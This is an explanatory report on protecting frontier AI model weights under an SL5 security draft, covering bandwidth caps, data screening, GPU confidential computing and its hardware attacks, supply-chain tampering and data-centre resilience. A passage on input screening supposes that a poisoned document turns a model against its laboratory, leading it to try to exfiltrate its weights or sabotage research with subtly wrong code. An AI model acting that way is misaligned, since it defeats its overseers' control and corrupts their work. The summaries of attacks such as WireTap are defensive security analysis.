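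The encrypted disks that the draft requires for such transfers can move data fairly quickly. One terabyte driven for four hours between sites averages about 556 megabits per second. The problem is the wait between deliveries. If a training step takes ten seconds, sites that swap disks once a day complete 8,640 steps between exchanges, and their copies of the model may diverge.

The drafters suggest using their daily exchange for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. The exchange may suit reinforcement learning better than other training, because a site can spend many hours on the attempts alone. But the model making the attempts grows steadily more out of date, and no laboratory appears to have published a test of daily exchanges at this scale.

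Data carried on disks also bypasses the cap. The draft requires "appropriate physical safeguards" for disks but does not list any. A thief needs the key as well as the disk to read encrypted data, so a laboratory should never let one courier have both. The risk of losing a disk also grows with the number of trips. If three sites each send a disk to the other two every day, couriers make 2,190 deliveries a year. If each disk has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being lost, the chance of losing at least one in a year is about 20 per cent. Delivering a finished model to three sites every quarter takes 12 trips a year, which lowers the chance to about 0.1 per cent.

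Moving a finished model to another site is therefore quite practical. Training smaller, less sensitive models across several sites is also practical, because these models can stay outside the enclaves and use the encrypted links. The largest training run needs a single site, unless the daily exchange works or the drafters relax the rule.

A cap also gives attackers a reason to use people instead of the network. Redwood Research proposed a building with one entrance, where guards search and scan staff on the way out and nothing else may leave. It accepted that a storage device without metal might still get through. Under this rule, a broken disk or accelerator could never go back to its manufacturer, so the operator would have to destroy it on site and buy a replacement.

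### Working near the weights

Researchers normally write a few lines of code, run them, look at the result and try again. Guo and Tomlinson list interactive shells, which allow this, among the ordinary services of a scientific supercomputer. The SL5 draft bans this way of working inside a Weight Enclave and requires approval for every program before it runs, because anyone able to run code at will could look for a way to get the weights out.

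The ban does little harm to routine work. A standard test, a planned training run or a tool for answering questions can be approved once and run thousands of times. Exploratory work suffers much more. If approval takes two hours, somebody who used to try twenty small changes in a working day, each depending on the last, will manage four. The draft sets no target for how quickly reviewers should respond.

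Mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works, is probably the hardest case. Suppose a researcher records a model's internal signals while it reads 500 tokens, and each token produces a million numbers of two bytes. The recording would be a gigabyte, and sending it out under a cap of 10 kilobits per second would take more than nine days. The analysis therefore has to run inside, where the researcher cannot experiment freely. The researcher could develop the tool on a smaller model outside and then submit it for approval, but that will not work for behaviour that only appears in the large model. Some of this research is meant to find out whether a model is dangerous, so slowing it down can harm safety as well as the laboratory's business.

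Redwood Research suggested letting researchers work in a second protected area beside the data centre. Data could move more freely between the two areas, with a stricter limit on what left the second one. This would help people who need large outputs but do not need direct access to the weights. But they would have to work on site, even if the data centre was remote.

### Screening what comes in

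A laboratory also has to bring in data, code and documents, any of which could be malicious. A data diode would stop anything from leaving by the same route, but it would not remove a hidden instruction from a document. The draft requires screening of everything a model might read, including images, audio, video and configuration files, but such screening remains unreliable against sophisticated attackers.

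Human reviewers can check what the software flags, but it may flag far more than they can handle. If a laboratory imported a million documents a day and the software wrongly flagged 1 per cent, checking those 10,000 documents at two minutes each would keep about 42 people busy for an eight-hour day. The draft lets a laboratory review only a sample, which reduces the work, but some flagged documents then get a decision without anyone looking at them closely. A looser threshold would flag fewer harmless documents but miss more hostile ones. Even if the software caught 90 per cent of hostile documents, an attacker who planted 100 would get about ten through.

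Large datasets that arrive occasionally are easiest to keep under this restriction, because reviewers can spend weeks on them before training starts. Published papers and software can come in the same way if researchers are willing to wait. Live web searches and conversations with outside systems are much harder to keep, because the screening would have to finish while the model was writing its answer.

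The bandwidth cap limits some of the damage when screening fails. A poisoned document might turn the model against the laboratory, but the model would still have to send terabytes of weights through a slow connection. Sabotaging the research would take little bandwidth, since one plausible but wrong line of code could be enough.

### What a trial would have to measure

No published study appears to have measured how much these restrictions together slow frontier research. The SL5 Task Force's mock data centres are meant to help measure this. A useful trial would give similar projects to teams working with and without the restrictions, and compare how long each took to reach a reliable result. It would also record where the time went, separating waits for code approval from waits for data screening, because a laboratory could shorten one without changing the other. Researchers may get faster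 as they learn the system, so a week-long trial could exaggerate the slowdown.

The trial would have to be fairly large. Suppose the standard deviation of project times is half the average. The organisers would then need about 100 projects in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 20 per cent slowdown at the usual level of statistical significance. If the restrictions made projects take 50 per cent longer, about 16 in each group would be enough. A small mock site could therefore rule out a very large slowdown but miss a smaller one that would still make a laboratory lose its lead.

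AI agents could make the larger trial affordable. They can repeat the same research tasks in both settings hundreds of times, and automated research is the main intended use in the draft. Human researchers would still have to take part, because they may react to frustrating rules by resigning or copying files to an unapproved laptop, and agents will not.

Security also needs a test. NIST's standard control on preventing data theft, which the draft adopts, requires regular attempts to get data out but lets each organisation decide how often. Testers could place a file of random numbers as large as the weights inside the enclave and try to remove it. Because random numbers barely compress, the test would measure the connection's real speed, and the laboratory could then work out how much faster a thief could remove a compressed model.

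Laboratories can start before they have a secure building. They could draw an imaginary boundary around the machines that hold the weights today and record everything that crosses it, including during the busiest second of the month. Anthropic found that introducing its own limits forced it to work out how data was leaving its systems, which also made it better at detecting intruders. From such a record, laboratories could tell whether the cap could be 10 kilobits per second or would have to be 10 megabits per second, a rate at which an eightfold-compressed copy of the trillion-parameter model could leave in about 28 hours.

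## Can the chips, firmware and suppliers be trusted?

Bandwidth limiters, encryptors, data diodes and accelerators protect the weights only if they work as their makers describe. A laboratory buys nearly all of this equipment from other companies, and it cannot tell by looking at a finished chip whether somebody has altered it. Accelerators are the hardest case, because they have to hold the weights unencrypted and only a few companies make them.

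### From a burned-in key to encrypted data

Confidential computing keeps data unreadable to the machine's operator. Cloud companies sell it to customers who would rather not have to trust them. A laboratory that owns its servers can also use it to protect model weights, since an intruder who takes over a server's operating system should still be unable to read them.

Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which are built into the server's main processor, create a confidential virtual machine that works like a sealed computer inside the server. The processor encrypts this machine's memory with keys that the host, meaning the rest of the server's software, never has. Nvidia's accelerators extend the sealed area to the GPU. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), this protects the model's weights, users' questions and the answers on both chips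 and on the links between them.

Before any data moves, the accelerator must prove its identity in a step called attestation. Nvidia publishes few details about how its H100 accelerator does this, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) pieced the process together in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*.

During manufacture, Nvidia burns a secret key into the chip, where only a small security processor can use it. When the chip starts, permanent code in it checks Nvidia's digital signature on the first piece of firmware before running it, and that firmware then checks the next piece. The chip also calculates fingerprints of its firmware and settings. These fingerprints are short numbers that change if a single byte changes. The chip combines the secret key with some of the fingerprints to make a second key, which it uses to sign a report of the fingerprints.

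A program in the confidential virtual machine checks the report. It follows a chain of five certificates from the chip to Nvidia's root certificate and asks an Nvidia service whether the company has withdrawn any of them. It then compares the fingerprints with a list of approved values from another Nvidia service. If everything matches, the accelerator can start work.

The main processor and the accelerator also agree on temporary keys and encrypt the data passing between them. The host can see the encrypted data but cannot read it. The accelerator decrypts it inside a protected region of its own memory, where a firewall keeps the host out. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) points out that the data in this region is not encrypted.

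A valid attestation report shows that a genuine Nvidia chip is running firmware that Nvidia approved. The firmware may still have flaws, and the chip may be in a different building from the one the buyer expects. An air-gapped site could not contact Nvidia's online services, so it would have to carry in copies of the company's lists. If those copies were out of date, the site might accept a certificate that Nvidia had already withdrawn.

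### What the SL5 draft requires of an accelerator

Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to protect the weights by itself, even if an attacker controls the server around it, taps its wires or physically attacks the chip. The table compares their requirements with Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, using their assessment and Nvidia's own account, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025).

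| Requirement in the SL5 draft | Nvidia Blackwell |
|---|---|
| A burned-in identity and attestation | Present |
| Memory the host cannot read, with the accelerator in control | The host is kept out, but this depends on the main processor's protection |
| Encrypted links between accelerators | Present for up to eight accelerators in one confidential virtual machine |
| Only firmware signed by the manufacturer | Present |
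| Only signed programs | The check depends on the main processor's protection |
| Tamper protection wherever data is readable | Nvidia excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" |
| No leaks through combinations of approved operations | Missing |

Blackwell improves on the previous generation, Hopper, whose multi-accelerator mode leaves the links between GPUs unencrypted. Nvidia removed that encryption to make the mode faster. Anyone who tapped those links could read parts of the model as they passed between chips.

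A more serious gap is that Nvidia's protection depends on the main processor. If an attacker breaks Intel's or AMD's protection, Nvidia's largely fails too, because the confidential virtual machine holds the data before it reaches the accelerator and has full control over the accelerator's configuration. An SL5 accelerator would keep the host out by itself, and accelerators would check one another's identity without the host's help.

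The last row of the table covers what Thiergart and colleagues call composition attacks. Suppose one approved operation copies a block of memory and another sends a block of results to the host. Each is harmless in normal use, but a compromised host could run them in an order that sends out the weights. The accelerator could prevent this by accepting operations only in an approved sequence. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for Huawei's Ascend accelerators, does this and also removes the need to trust the main processor. An American laboratory is unlikely to buy Huawei's chips, but the design suggests that the requirement can be met.

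A laboratory could instead merge many small operations into a few large ones and verify that none of these can leak data, alone or together. It could do this without the chip maker's help, but the software would be more complicated. The drafters do not yet know whether either method would work for training or for research into a model's internal workings.

Existing protections also reduce speed. Yin and Wang found that arithmetic on Nvidia's B300 accelerators ran at 99.8 per cent of its normal rate in confidential mode, but that a service answering questions produced 13 to 27 per cent less output. Most of the loss came from the connection between the main processor and the accelerator, where transfers that normally overlap had to run one after another. At a loss of 20 per cent, an operator would need 125,000 accelerators to do the work of 100,000.

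Better software can recover much of this lost performance. Changing one setting closed 57 per cent of the gap in one test, and a redesigned loading program cut the time to load a large model from 287 seconds to about eight. Yin and Wang work for Phala, which sells confidential computing services, and most of their B300 figures come from single runs. They did not test the networks that connect racks, so their results are of little use for estimating how much encryption would slow an entire training cluster.

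Researchers found another gap when several B300 accelerators work together. The switches between these chips take their settings from software on the host, and attestation covers neither that software nor the routes it sets. The links are encrypted, which should limit what a wrong route reveals, but the user still has to trust the host to configure the switches.

Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin system extends confidential computing to a whole rack, according to the company's *Confidential AI Solutions*. Thiergart and colleagues assessed Blackwell, so some of their criticisms may not apply to Vera Rubin. They list as an open question whether accelerators that meet all their requirements will exist in time.

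### Attacks with a soldering iron

In autumn 2025, two teams of university researchers published three attacks on the memory encryption in Intel and AMD processors. Each attack used an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and its memory.

Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium built Battering RAM with colleagues in Birmingham. The university reports that their interposer redirects the processor to memory it should not reach. The other team, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, used interposers that only watch the traffic. Its WireTap attack extracted the key that an Intel server uses for attestation (SecurityWeek, *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*) in less than 45 minutes (SC Media, *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*). The team then extended the method to current servers with newer DDR5 memory, and *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues,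 2026) summarises the results.

| Attack | Equipment | Access needed | What it defeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under 50 euros | Brief access to the motherboard | Intel SGX (an older system that protects single programs) and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with DDR4 memory |
| WireTap | Under $1,000, second-hand | Physical access to the server | Attestation for Intel SGX, on servers with DDR4 memory |
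| TEE.fail | Under $1,000, second-hand | Physical access and control of the operating system's core | Attestation for Intel SGX and TDX, and secrets inside AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with DDR5 memory |

All three attacks work because the processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same scrambled value. If a program stores either "yes" or "no" at one address, an eavesdropper sees only two scrambled values, and can work out which is which by watching what the program does next. Intel's earlier design for personal computers produced a different value with every write. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave this up for servers to raise the memory it could protect from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. The encryption circuit is part of the processor, so a software update cannot fix the weakness.

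The most damaging result was forged attestation. With a key from a fully updated Intel machine, Chuang and colleagues could sign false reports that a program was running under protection. They also passed Nvidia's check while running the work without any protection, by presenting an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. A laboratory that sent its weights to such a machine would be handing them to the attacker.

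Intel and AMD do not plan to fix these weaknesses. Intel (2025) responded to the Battering RAM and WireTap attacks by saying that its memory encryption was never meant to stop such attacks, as it had stated in 2021, and that it would not list them in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that physical attacks are out of scope and that AMD plans no countermeasures.

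Intel and AMD had both disclosed this limit in advance, so the accusation that they misled careful buyers is weak. The limit still matters, since many customers use confidential computing because they do not trust the operator, who can open the server at any time. Nvidia is less consistent. Its August 2025 paper lists protection against interposers on memory connections as a goal, but relies on Intel and AMD to protect the server's main memory, and their protections do not cover such attacks.

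A laboratory that guards its own building is much safer than a cloud customer, because an attacker has to get an interposer into the server. *TEE Anchor* (2026) makes this point about well-guarded data centres in general. For a state, access matters far more than the price of the equipment, and KU Leuven names maintenance staff and government surveillance as two ways to get access. The SL5 draft's rule that two people must always be present would make it harder for a technician to fit the device unseen, but it would not help if somebody had fitted the device before delivery.

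### Why attackers want the firmware

Attackers value firmware because it runs beneath the operating system, where the server's security software rarely inspects it. An accelerator's protections also depend on firmware, so an attacker who could change it might switch off memory isolation and attestation.

The baseboard management controller on each server's motherboard is an especially useful target for attackers. Nertney and Mandakolathur point out that it has its own network connection, so an intruder with a technician's login could work remotely as if sitting at the server with a screen and keyboard. A flaw in MegaRAC, controller software that several server makers use, let intruders bypass the login. In June 2025 the American cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit.

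In confidential mode, Nvidia's accelerators give the controller only anonymous health readings and close a debugging port. This stops an intruder in the controller from reaching data on the accelerator, but the intruder could still turn the server off, since Nvidia's design does not guarantee availability.

Processors have their own firmware, and its protections can fail too. According to the blog Unmitigated Risk, Google found a flaw in how AMD processors checked the signatures on microcode, the built-in instructions that control how a processor carries out commands. The flaw, made public in February 2025, arose because AMD had used an unsuitable mathematical function. An attacker could use it to load malicious microcode on a machine that was supposed to be protected.

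*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract the secret seed from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors make their attestation keys. Whoever has that seed could presumably sign reports stating that a vulnerable processor is up to date. The attack concerns an older generation of processors, but it shows that a secret burned into a chip can be extracted without physical access.

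Requiring signed firmware stops most outsiders from installing their own, but it makes the manufacturer's signing key extremely valuable to attackers. A state that stole the key, or recruited someone allowed to use it, could produce malicious firmware that every accelerator would accept. In the SolarWinds case, the attackers' code reached customers inside a genuine signed update. Checking firmware against approved fingerprints would not help if the manufacturer had unknowingly approved the malicious version.

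Nvidia usually delivers some of its accelerator firmware with the driver, the software that lets the operating system use the chip. A laboratory that carries a new driver across its air gap may therefore also install new firmware. It can test each release on a few isolated machines first, but a careful attacker could write malicious code that stays inactive until after the tests.

### An accelerator from design to rack

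A state can interfere with an accelerator long before the laboratory receives it. The design stage takes years, involves many engineers, and uses circuit designs and software from other companies. A spy among the engineers could add a weakness that looks like an honest mistake, and every chip made from the design would contain it. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want suppliers to vet anyone with access to the hardware development environment.

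Nvidia and most of its rivals then send the designs for their leading chips to the same manufacturer, the Taiwanese company TSMC. Thiergart and colleagues warn that somebody who tampered with a chip there could add a hidden circuit that bypasses every other protection. This would be technically difficult, since the chip would still have to work and pass the manufacturer's tests. Copying the secret keys during manufacture might be easier, and would let the thief imitate genuine accelerators without altering any.

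Governments might want AI chips to report their location so that inspectors could check compliance with an AI treaty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats a chip's private key as the main weak point in such a scheme, because anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

After manufacture, other companies join the chip to its memory, mount it on a board and build the board into a server. They add a management controller, power circuits and network cards, each with its own suppliers and often its own firmware. A saboteur at this stage could add a small component without altering the chip itself. Thiergart and colleagues want security requirements written into every subcontract, and background checks extended to suppliers four or five steps removed from the laboratory. The laboratory may struggle even to identify those suppliers.

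An attacker can also open a finished server on its way to the customer. According to documents that Edward Snowden leaked, American agents intercepted network equipment bound for foreign buyers, installed surveillance devices and sent it on. Sealed crates and guarded lorries make this harder. Knowing exactly which chips the manufacturer shipped also helps, because the laboratory can then detect a replaced chip, though perhaps not an added one.

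The danger continues after installation because accelerators fail and replacement parts keep arriving. Failed accelerators may still contain keys or fragments of data, which is another reason to destroy them on site.

### Sampling, inspection and second suppliers

Thiergart and colleagues propose that laboratories test a sample of accelerators before a delivery is accepted. They would check that the host cannot read protected memory, that attestation produces valid proofs and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. These tests are good at finding features that do not work but much worse at finding deliberate tampering, which may stay hidden until later. For example, the Battering RAM interposer behaves normally and passes the checks that a server runs at startup. Its researchers say it then becomes malicious "with just a flip of a switch" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025).

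Sample size also matters. Suppose a laboratory receives 100,000 accelerators, a state has altered 1,000 of them, and the test always recognises an altered one. Testing 300 would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the state had altered only ten, testing 300 would give a 3 per cent chance, and the laboratory would have to test about 26,000 to reach 95 per cent.

An attacker who wants the weights may need only a few altered chips, because about ten accelerators can hold a whole model. Sampling therefore works best against a fault that affects the entire batch. The altered chips would also have to end up in the right servers, which the laboratory can make less likely by assigning accelerators to the Weight Enclave at random.

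Physical inspection can find alterations that functional tests miss. The draft suggests X-raying the hardware, analysing its materials and taking electrical measurements, before first use and at intervals afterwards. An X-ray could show an interposer or an extra component on a board. Finding a few changed transistors among the tens of billions in a modern accelerator is far harder, especially for an inspector who has no copy of the original design. Some of the most thorough methods also destroy the chip.

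Buying from several suppliers helps a laboratory keep working if one of them fails, but it does less for secrecy. Suppose a laboratory runs its best model on chips from two accelerator makers, and each maker's chips have a 5 per cent chance of containing a backdoor. The chance that at least one backdoor can reach the weights is then almost 10 per cent. A laboratory can put two encryptors in a row so that an attacker has to defeat both, but it can't do this with accelerators because each one needs the weights in readable form.

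Custom parts avoid some of these risks. A laboratory or government could commission its own guard or bandwidth limiter, keep the design files and have outsiders check them. This is realistic because these devices are simple. Designing an accelerator, by contrast, takes years and a large specialist team, so only the biggest companies, such as Google and Amazon, have done it for their own data centres, and even they depend on outside factories.

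Buyers have less bargaining power because there are so few chip makers. Thiergart and colleagues want purchase contracts to specify every security feature, but a company with more orders than it can fill has little reason to agree. A laboratory that refused to buy Blackwell chips because of their gaps would have few alternatives, and the draft does not identify a commercial accelerator that meets all the requirements. Thiergart and colleagues think the US government's Trusted Foundry programme, which approves chip suppliers for sensitive work, could help with some components, but private companies can use it only for government contracts. A government could also ban particular suppliers, which would remove a known risk but would not produce a better chip.

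### Checking a chip without its maker

Gu and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University show roughly how much skilled outsiders can learn about Nvidia's H100. They read Nvidia's patents and open driver code, intercepted messages between the driver and the chip, and scanned the addresses through which a host can read the chip's control settings. Confidential mode hid nearly all of them, but 1,042 fields still returned values, and Nvidia has not published what most of those fields mean.

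Gu and colleagues also found that the driver encrypted the content of its commands to the accelerator but left much of the accompanying information readable. A compromised host could use this information to follow the accelerator's activity, and perhaps to repeat or drop commands, though this is much less serious than reading the weights. They reported all their findings to Nvidia and recommended encrypting the rest. They could not assess the route that ordinary AI programs use to send data, because Nvidia has not released the source code for that software. Outsiders can therefore find some flaws without the maker's help but cannot show that none remain.

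Chuang and colleagues suggest keeping a list of processors known to be in secure places and sending secrets only to those. The laboratory would record each chip's identity when it arrived. This would block a forged report from an unknown machine, but it would not help if an attacker had copied a listed chip's key or if the chip had a backdoor when it arrived.

Another option is to add protection around chips that the laboratory cannot change. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a secure processor beside the accelerator, inside an enclosure that could destroy the chip if it detected tampering. The paper estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing accelerators. That would be faster than waiting for a new generation of chips, and the laboratory could choose who built the enclosure. But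 the enclosure would have no effect on a flaw already inside the accelerator, and a false alarm could destroy expensive equipment.

It is safest to assume that some accelerators may be compromised, but a designer can limit what a compromised one could do. A hidden circuit that copies the model weights still has to get them out of the building. A bandwidth cap from a different supplier would slow the transfer, and shielding would block radio signals. Neither defence depends on the accelerator working as its maker describes. This is a strong reason to keep the cap simple and separate from the accelerators, however much protection confidential computing can offer.

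Sabotage is harder to contain, because an altered chip can spoil a training run without sending anything out. The laboratory could repeat part of the work on another company's accelerators and compare the results, allowing for the tiny differences that are normal between chips. If it repeated a random 1 per cent of the steps and a saboteur had corrupted ten steps, it would have about a 10 per cent chance of catching at least one. Even if it caught one, the engineers might attribute the error to an ordinary defective chip, since every large cluster contains some.

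## Can a site keep running under attack?

A government that only wants to stop a rival's AI work can cut off a data centre's electricity, stop its cooling or bomb the building, none of which requires tampering with chips. In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Gulf, and six months later Amazon said it could not recover some of its customers' data.

### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf sites

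The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Gulf countries that host American forces. On 1 March, drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Another drone came down near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centre reliability, called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud providers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. These were general cloud sites, but AI data centres depend on the same kinds of power and cooling equipment.

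AWS at first reported only that "objects" had caused "sparks and fire", according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. On 3 March it confirmed that drones had damaged the buildings and interrupted their power, and that water used to fight the fires had caused further damage. Local fire departments shut off both the power and the generators while they worked, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. Even an undamaged generator could not have kept the servers running during that time.

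The strikes disrupted about 60 AWS services. Several large UAE banks, two payments companies and the ride-hailing and delivery firm Careem reported problems.

Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports that Iran's Fars News Agency said the Bahrain site was targeted deliberately because it supported enemy military and intelligence work. The American military uses AWS and reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude on it for some intelligence tasks. AWS declined to comment on Iran's claim, and it is not publicly known whether the strikes affected any military computing. An Air Force contractor quoted by Tom's Hardware said that the more sensitive government workloads stay in facilities inside the United States, although some contractors' data may have been at the damaged sites. If that is right, the strikes probably harmed banks and delivery apps more than they harmed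 the American military.

Iran's later claims are weak evidence of the damage. In April its Revolutionary Guard said it had "attacked and destroyed" Amazon's Bahrain centre, this time in retaliation for assassinations, according to Ynetnews' *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks*. In July it claimed to have destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure there with cruise missiles. Euronews (2026) had no response from Amazon or either government when it published that claim. The Guard also said it had hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai, but the city's media office said this was false (China Daily, 2026).

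Amazon's estimates of the repair time kept growing. In Bahrain, it predicted "many hours" on the morning of 2 March and at least a day by that afternoon, according to company messages reproduced in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reports that on 30 April Amazon expected repairs in the UAE to take several months, and that 37 services there were still disrupted. Amazon had stopped billing customers in both countries.

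On 15 September AWS gave up on restoring any data that existed only in Bahrain or in one part of its UAE operation. A second group of Bahrain facilities had failed in April, which took the whole operation there offline (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*). Amazon promised its next report on Bahrain for early 2027. Most customers had already moved elsewhere, using backups or whatever data they could still reach.

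### Why three zones were not enough

AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, which are separate data centres with their own power, cooling and network connections. Fast cables join the zones, so a customer can spread its work over several of them and carry on if one fails. This works well against ordinary accidents, because a burst pipe in one building doesn't affect the others, but badly against an enemy who can attack several buildings on the same day. Iran disabled two of the three zones in AWS's UAE region.

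If each of three zones has an independent 1 per cent chance per year of a disabling accident, the chance of losing at least two in a year is about 0.03 per cent. Suppose there is also a 2 per cent chance per year of a war in which the enemy has a 60 per cent chance of disabling each zone. The war alone brings a 1.3 per cent chance of losing at least two, more than 40 times the figure for accidents. Better generators and sprinklers would barely change the total.

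The surviving zone may also be too small. If each of three zones normally runs at 60 per cent of its capacity, two can take over the work of the third and run at 90 per cent. One zone alone could do only 56 per cent of the region's work. In the UAE, AWS reported that the third zone kept operating normally, but that some of its services had problems because they depended on the damaged zones.

AWS keeps a region's zones within 100 kilometres of one another so that the links between them stay fast. The zones are therefore usually in the same country and often face the same enemy. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* points out that customers are responsible for their own backups outside the region, and that the usual recovery plans failed when two zones were lost at once.

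A bank can restart its software in Frankfurt if it has a recent backup. A laboratory that loses its largest training cluster will struggle to find another of the same size, because companies are already competing for accelerators. In *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026), the head of an AWS partner firm remarks on how scarce computing capacity has become. A copy of the latest checkpoint would save the laboratory's progress, but the laboratory might wait months for somewhere to resume training.

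Amazon is replacing its damaged UAE equipment but does not appear to have announced a new design for its zones. The UAE had planned a 5-gigawatt AI campus on 26 square kilometres of Abu Dhabi, one of the largest such projects outside the United States. After the strikes, officials began considering a network of sites around the country instead, some of them underground, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters report based on six unnamed sources.

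The campus's $30 billion first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, would stay where it is, with some added protection. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said that work was going to plan and that the details were under continuous review. Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to approval, or how it would affect costs and completion dates.

### How an intruder could stop the same machines

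Hackers can sometimes disrupt a site as Iran did with drones, by sending a few commands to its power and cooling equipment. Programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that each run a few machines, control this equipment. A controller on a cooling circuit reads the temperature many times a second, compares it with a target and adjusts the pumps and valves. Operators change the targets from a central screen, and the manufacturer may be able to change them remotely. Other controllers start the generators when the mains supply fails and switch the building to generator power.

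An intruder who can change the cooling system's targets can stop the cooling. If the intruder also controls the central screen, the screen may keep showing normal temperatures. A site therefore needs some thermometers and alarms that do not report through the same network.

A dense hall leaves very little time to react. Coolant flows through metal plates on top of the accelerators, picks up their heat and passes it to a separate water circuit, which carries it to chillers or cooling towers outside. When the cooling stops, the time before the coolant becomes too hot is roughly

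t = m × c × ΔT / P

where t is in seconds, m is the mass of coolant in kilograms, c is the energy needed to warm a kilogram by one degree (about 4,200 joules for water), ΔT is the temperature rise the equipment can tolerate and P is the heat output in watts.

One of Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell racks produces about 120,000 watts of heat. Suppose the coolant can warm by 20 degrees before it is too hot. If the pumps stop and only the 10 litres already inside the rack can absorb heat, the coolant reaches that limit in seven seconds. If the pumps keep running but the chillers stop, and each rack has 200 litres in circulation, it reaches the limit in about 2 minutes 20 seconds. The chips would probably survive, because they slow down and then switch themselves off when they get too hot, but the training run would stop.

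A power cut can have the same effect. Batteries usually keep the servers running for the short time that generators take to start, but large chillers often have no battery supply and may need several minutes to restart, leaving the servers running without cooling. Some operators cover the gap with a tank of chilled water. The tank would have to hold about 1,400 cubic metres, more than half an Olympic swimming pool, to absorb ten minutes of heat from a 100-megawatt hall while warming by 10 degrees.

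### What happened in Poland

No state is known to have stopped an AI data centre in this way, but hackers have damaged the same kinds of equipment at energy sites. In December 2025 they attacked more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms, along with a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team, found that the hackers had damaged controllers at the farms' grid connections. The farms kept generating electricity and the heating plant kept running, but the grid company could no longer monitor or control the farms remotely.

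In the CyberScoop opinion piece *Why 'secure-by-design' systems are non-negotiable in the AI era*, Jeffrey Knight of the security firm InfraShield calls this the first cyberattack aimed directly at such small, scattered power sources in a NATO country. Knight links it to Sandworm, a Russian military hacking group. CERT Polska connected the attackers' infrastructure to a different Russian group, so the attribution is less certain than he suggests.

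Encouragingly, the turbines kept turning without instructions from outside. But the hackers disabled some of the controllers, and a disabled controller is harder to fix than a stolen password. A data centre with similar damage would need spare controllers, clean copies of their settings and someone on site who could install them. If it ordered the parts after the attack, its undamaged accelerators might sit idle for weeks.

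### Power equipment that its maker can switch off

An attacker may not have to break into a data centre's equipment if the manufacturer already has access to it. A data centre's battery backup contains inverters, which convert direct current from batteries or solar panels into the alternating current that most equipment uses. Many inverters can connect to the manufacturer's servers for monitoring and software updates.

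Reuters reported in May 2025 that American specialists had found undocumented communication devices, including cellular radios, in some Chinese-made inverters and batteries. Its sources did not name the manufacturers or say how many devices they had found, and a hidden radio does not prove that anyone planned sabotage. Reuters also reported that someone in China had disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere in November 2024, which led to a dispute between two suppliers. The November incident is more useful to a designer, because an ordinary maintenance connection may be enough to switch equipment off.

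A ban on Chinese equipment would not remove the danger. A European manufacturer might buy its communication modules from China, or a hacker might break into the manufacturer's own network. WilmerHale also recommends that developers find out who ultimately owns each supplier. It would be safer to prevent all manufacturers, whatever their nationality, from sending commands to a working site. The operator would then have to install updates by hand and would lose the early warnings that some manufacturers provide by monitoring their equipment remotely. A data diode, which lets readings out but no commands in, would preserve those warnings.

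### When a large site drops off the grid

Attackers could also use a data centre to harm everyone else on the same grid. Power stations have to match their output to demand from second to second. If a huge data centre suddenly disconnects, the surplus raises the grid's voltage and speeds up its generators, and other equipment may disconnect to avoid damage.

On 10 July 2024, a fault on a high-voltage line disturbed the voltage several times in quick succession, and about 60 data centres in Northern Virginia switched to backup power. The grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand almost at once. These transfers were meant to protect the data centres' equipment, and the grid's operators brought the voltage back under control. A 5-gigawatt campus could remove more than three times as much demand, and an attacker who controlled its switches could disconnect it when the grid was least able to cope.

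Designers can make a site less likely to black out the region that supplies it by splitting the site into blocks that reconnect separately and slowly, and by setting its equipment to tolerate brief voltage dips. These settings need local limits that no remote command can override. The servers and batteries are then exposed to more disturbances, which wears out some equipment sooner.

### Keeping power and cooling running

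Knight wants operators to divide their control systems into separate networks for building management, generators, batteries and the grid connection, so that an intruder who gets into the ventilation controls cannot easily reach the generators. He would put data diodes between these networks and the company's office systems. He also wants operators to keep a continuously updated list of every controller, sensor and gateway, because they cannot isolate a device they have forgotten about. Knight's firm sells security services to such sites, but Volt Typhoon's route from office networks towards control systems supports his advice.

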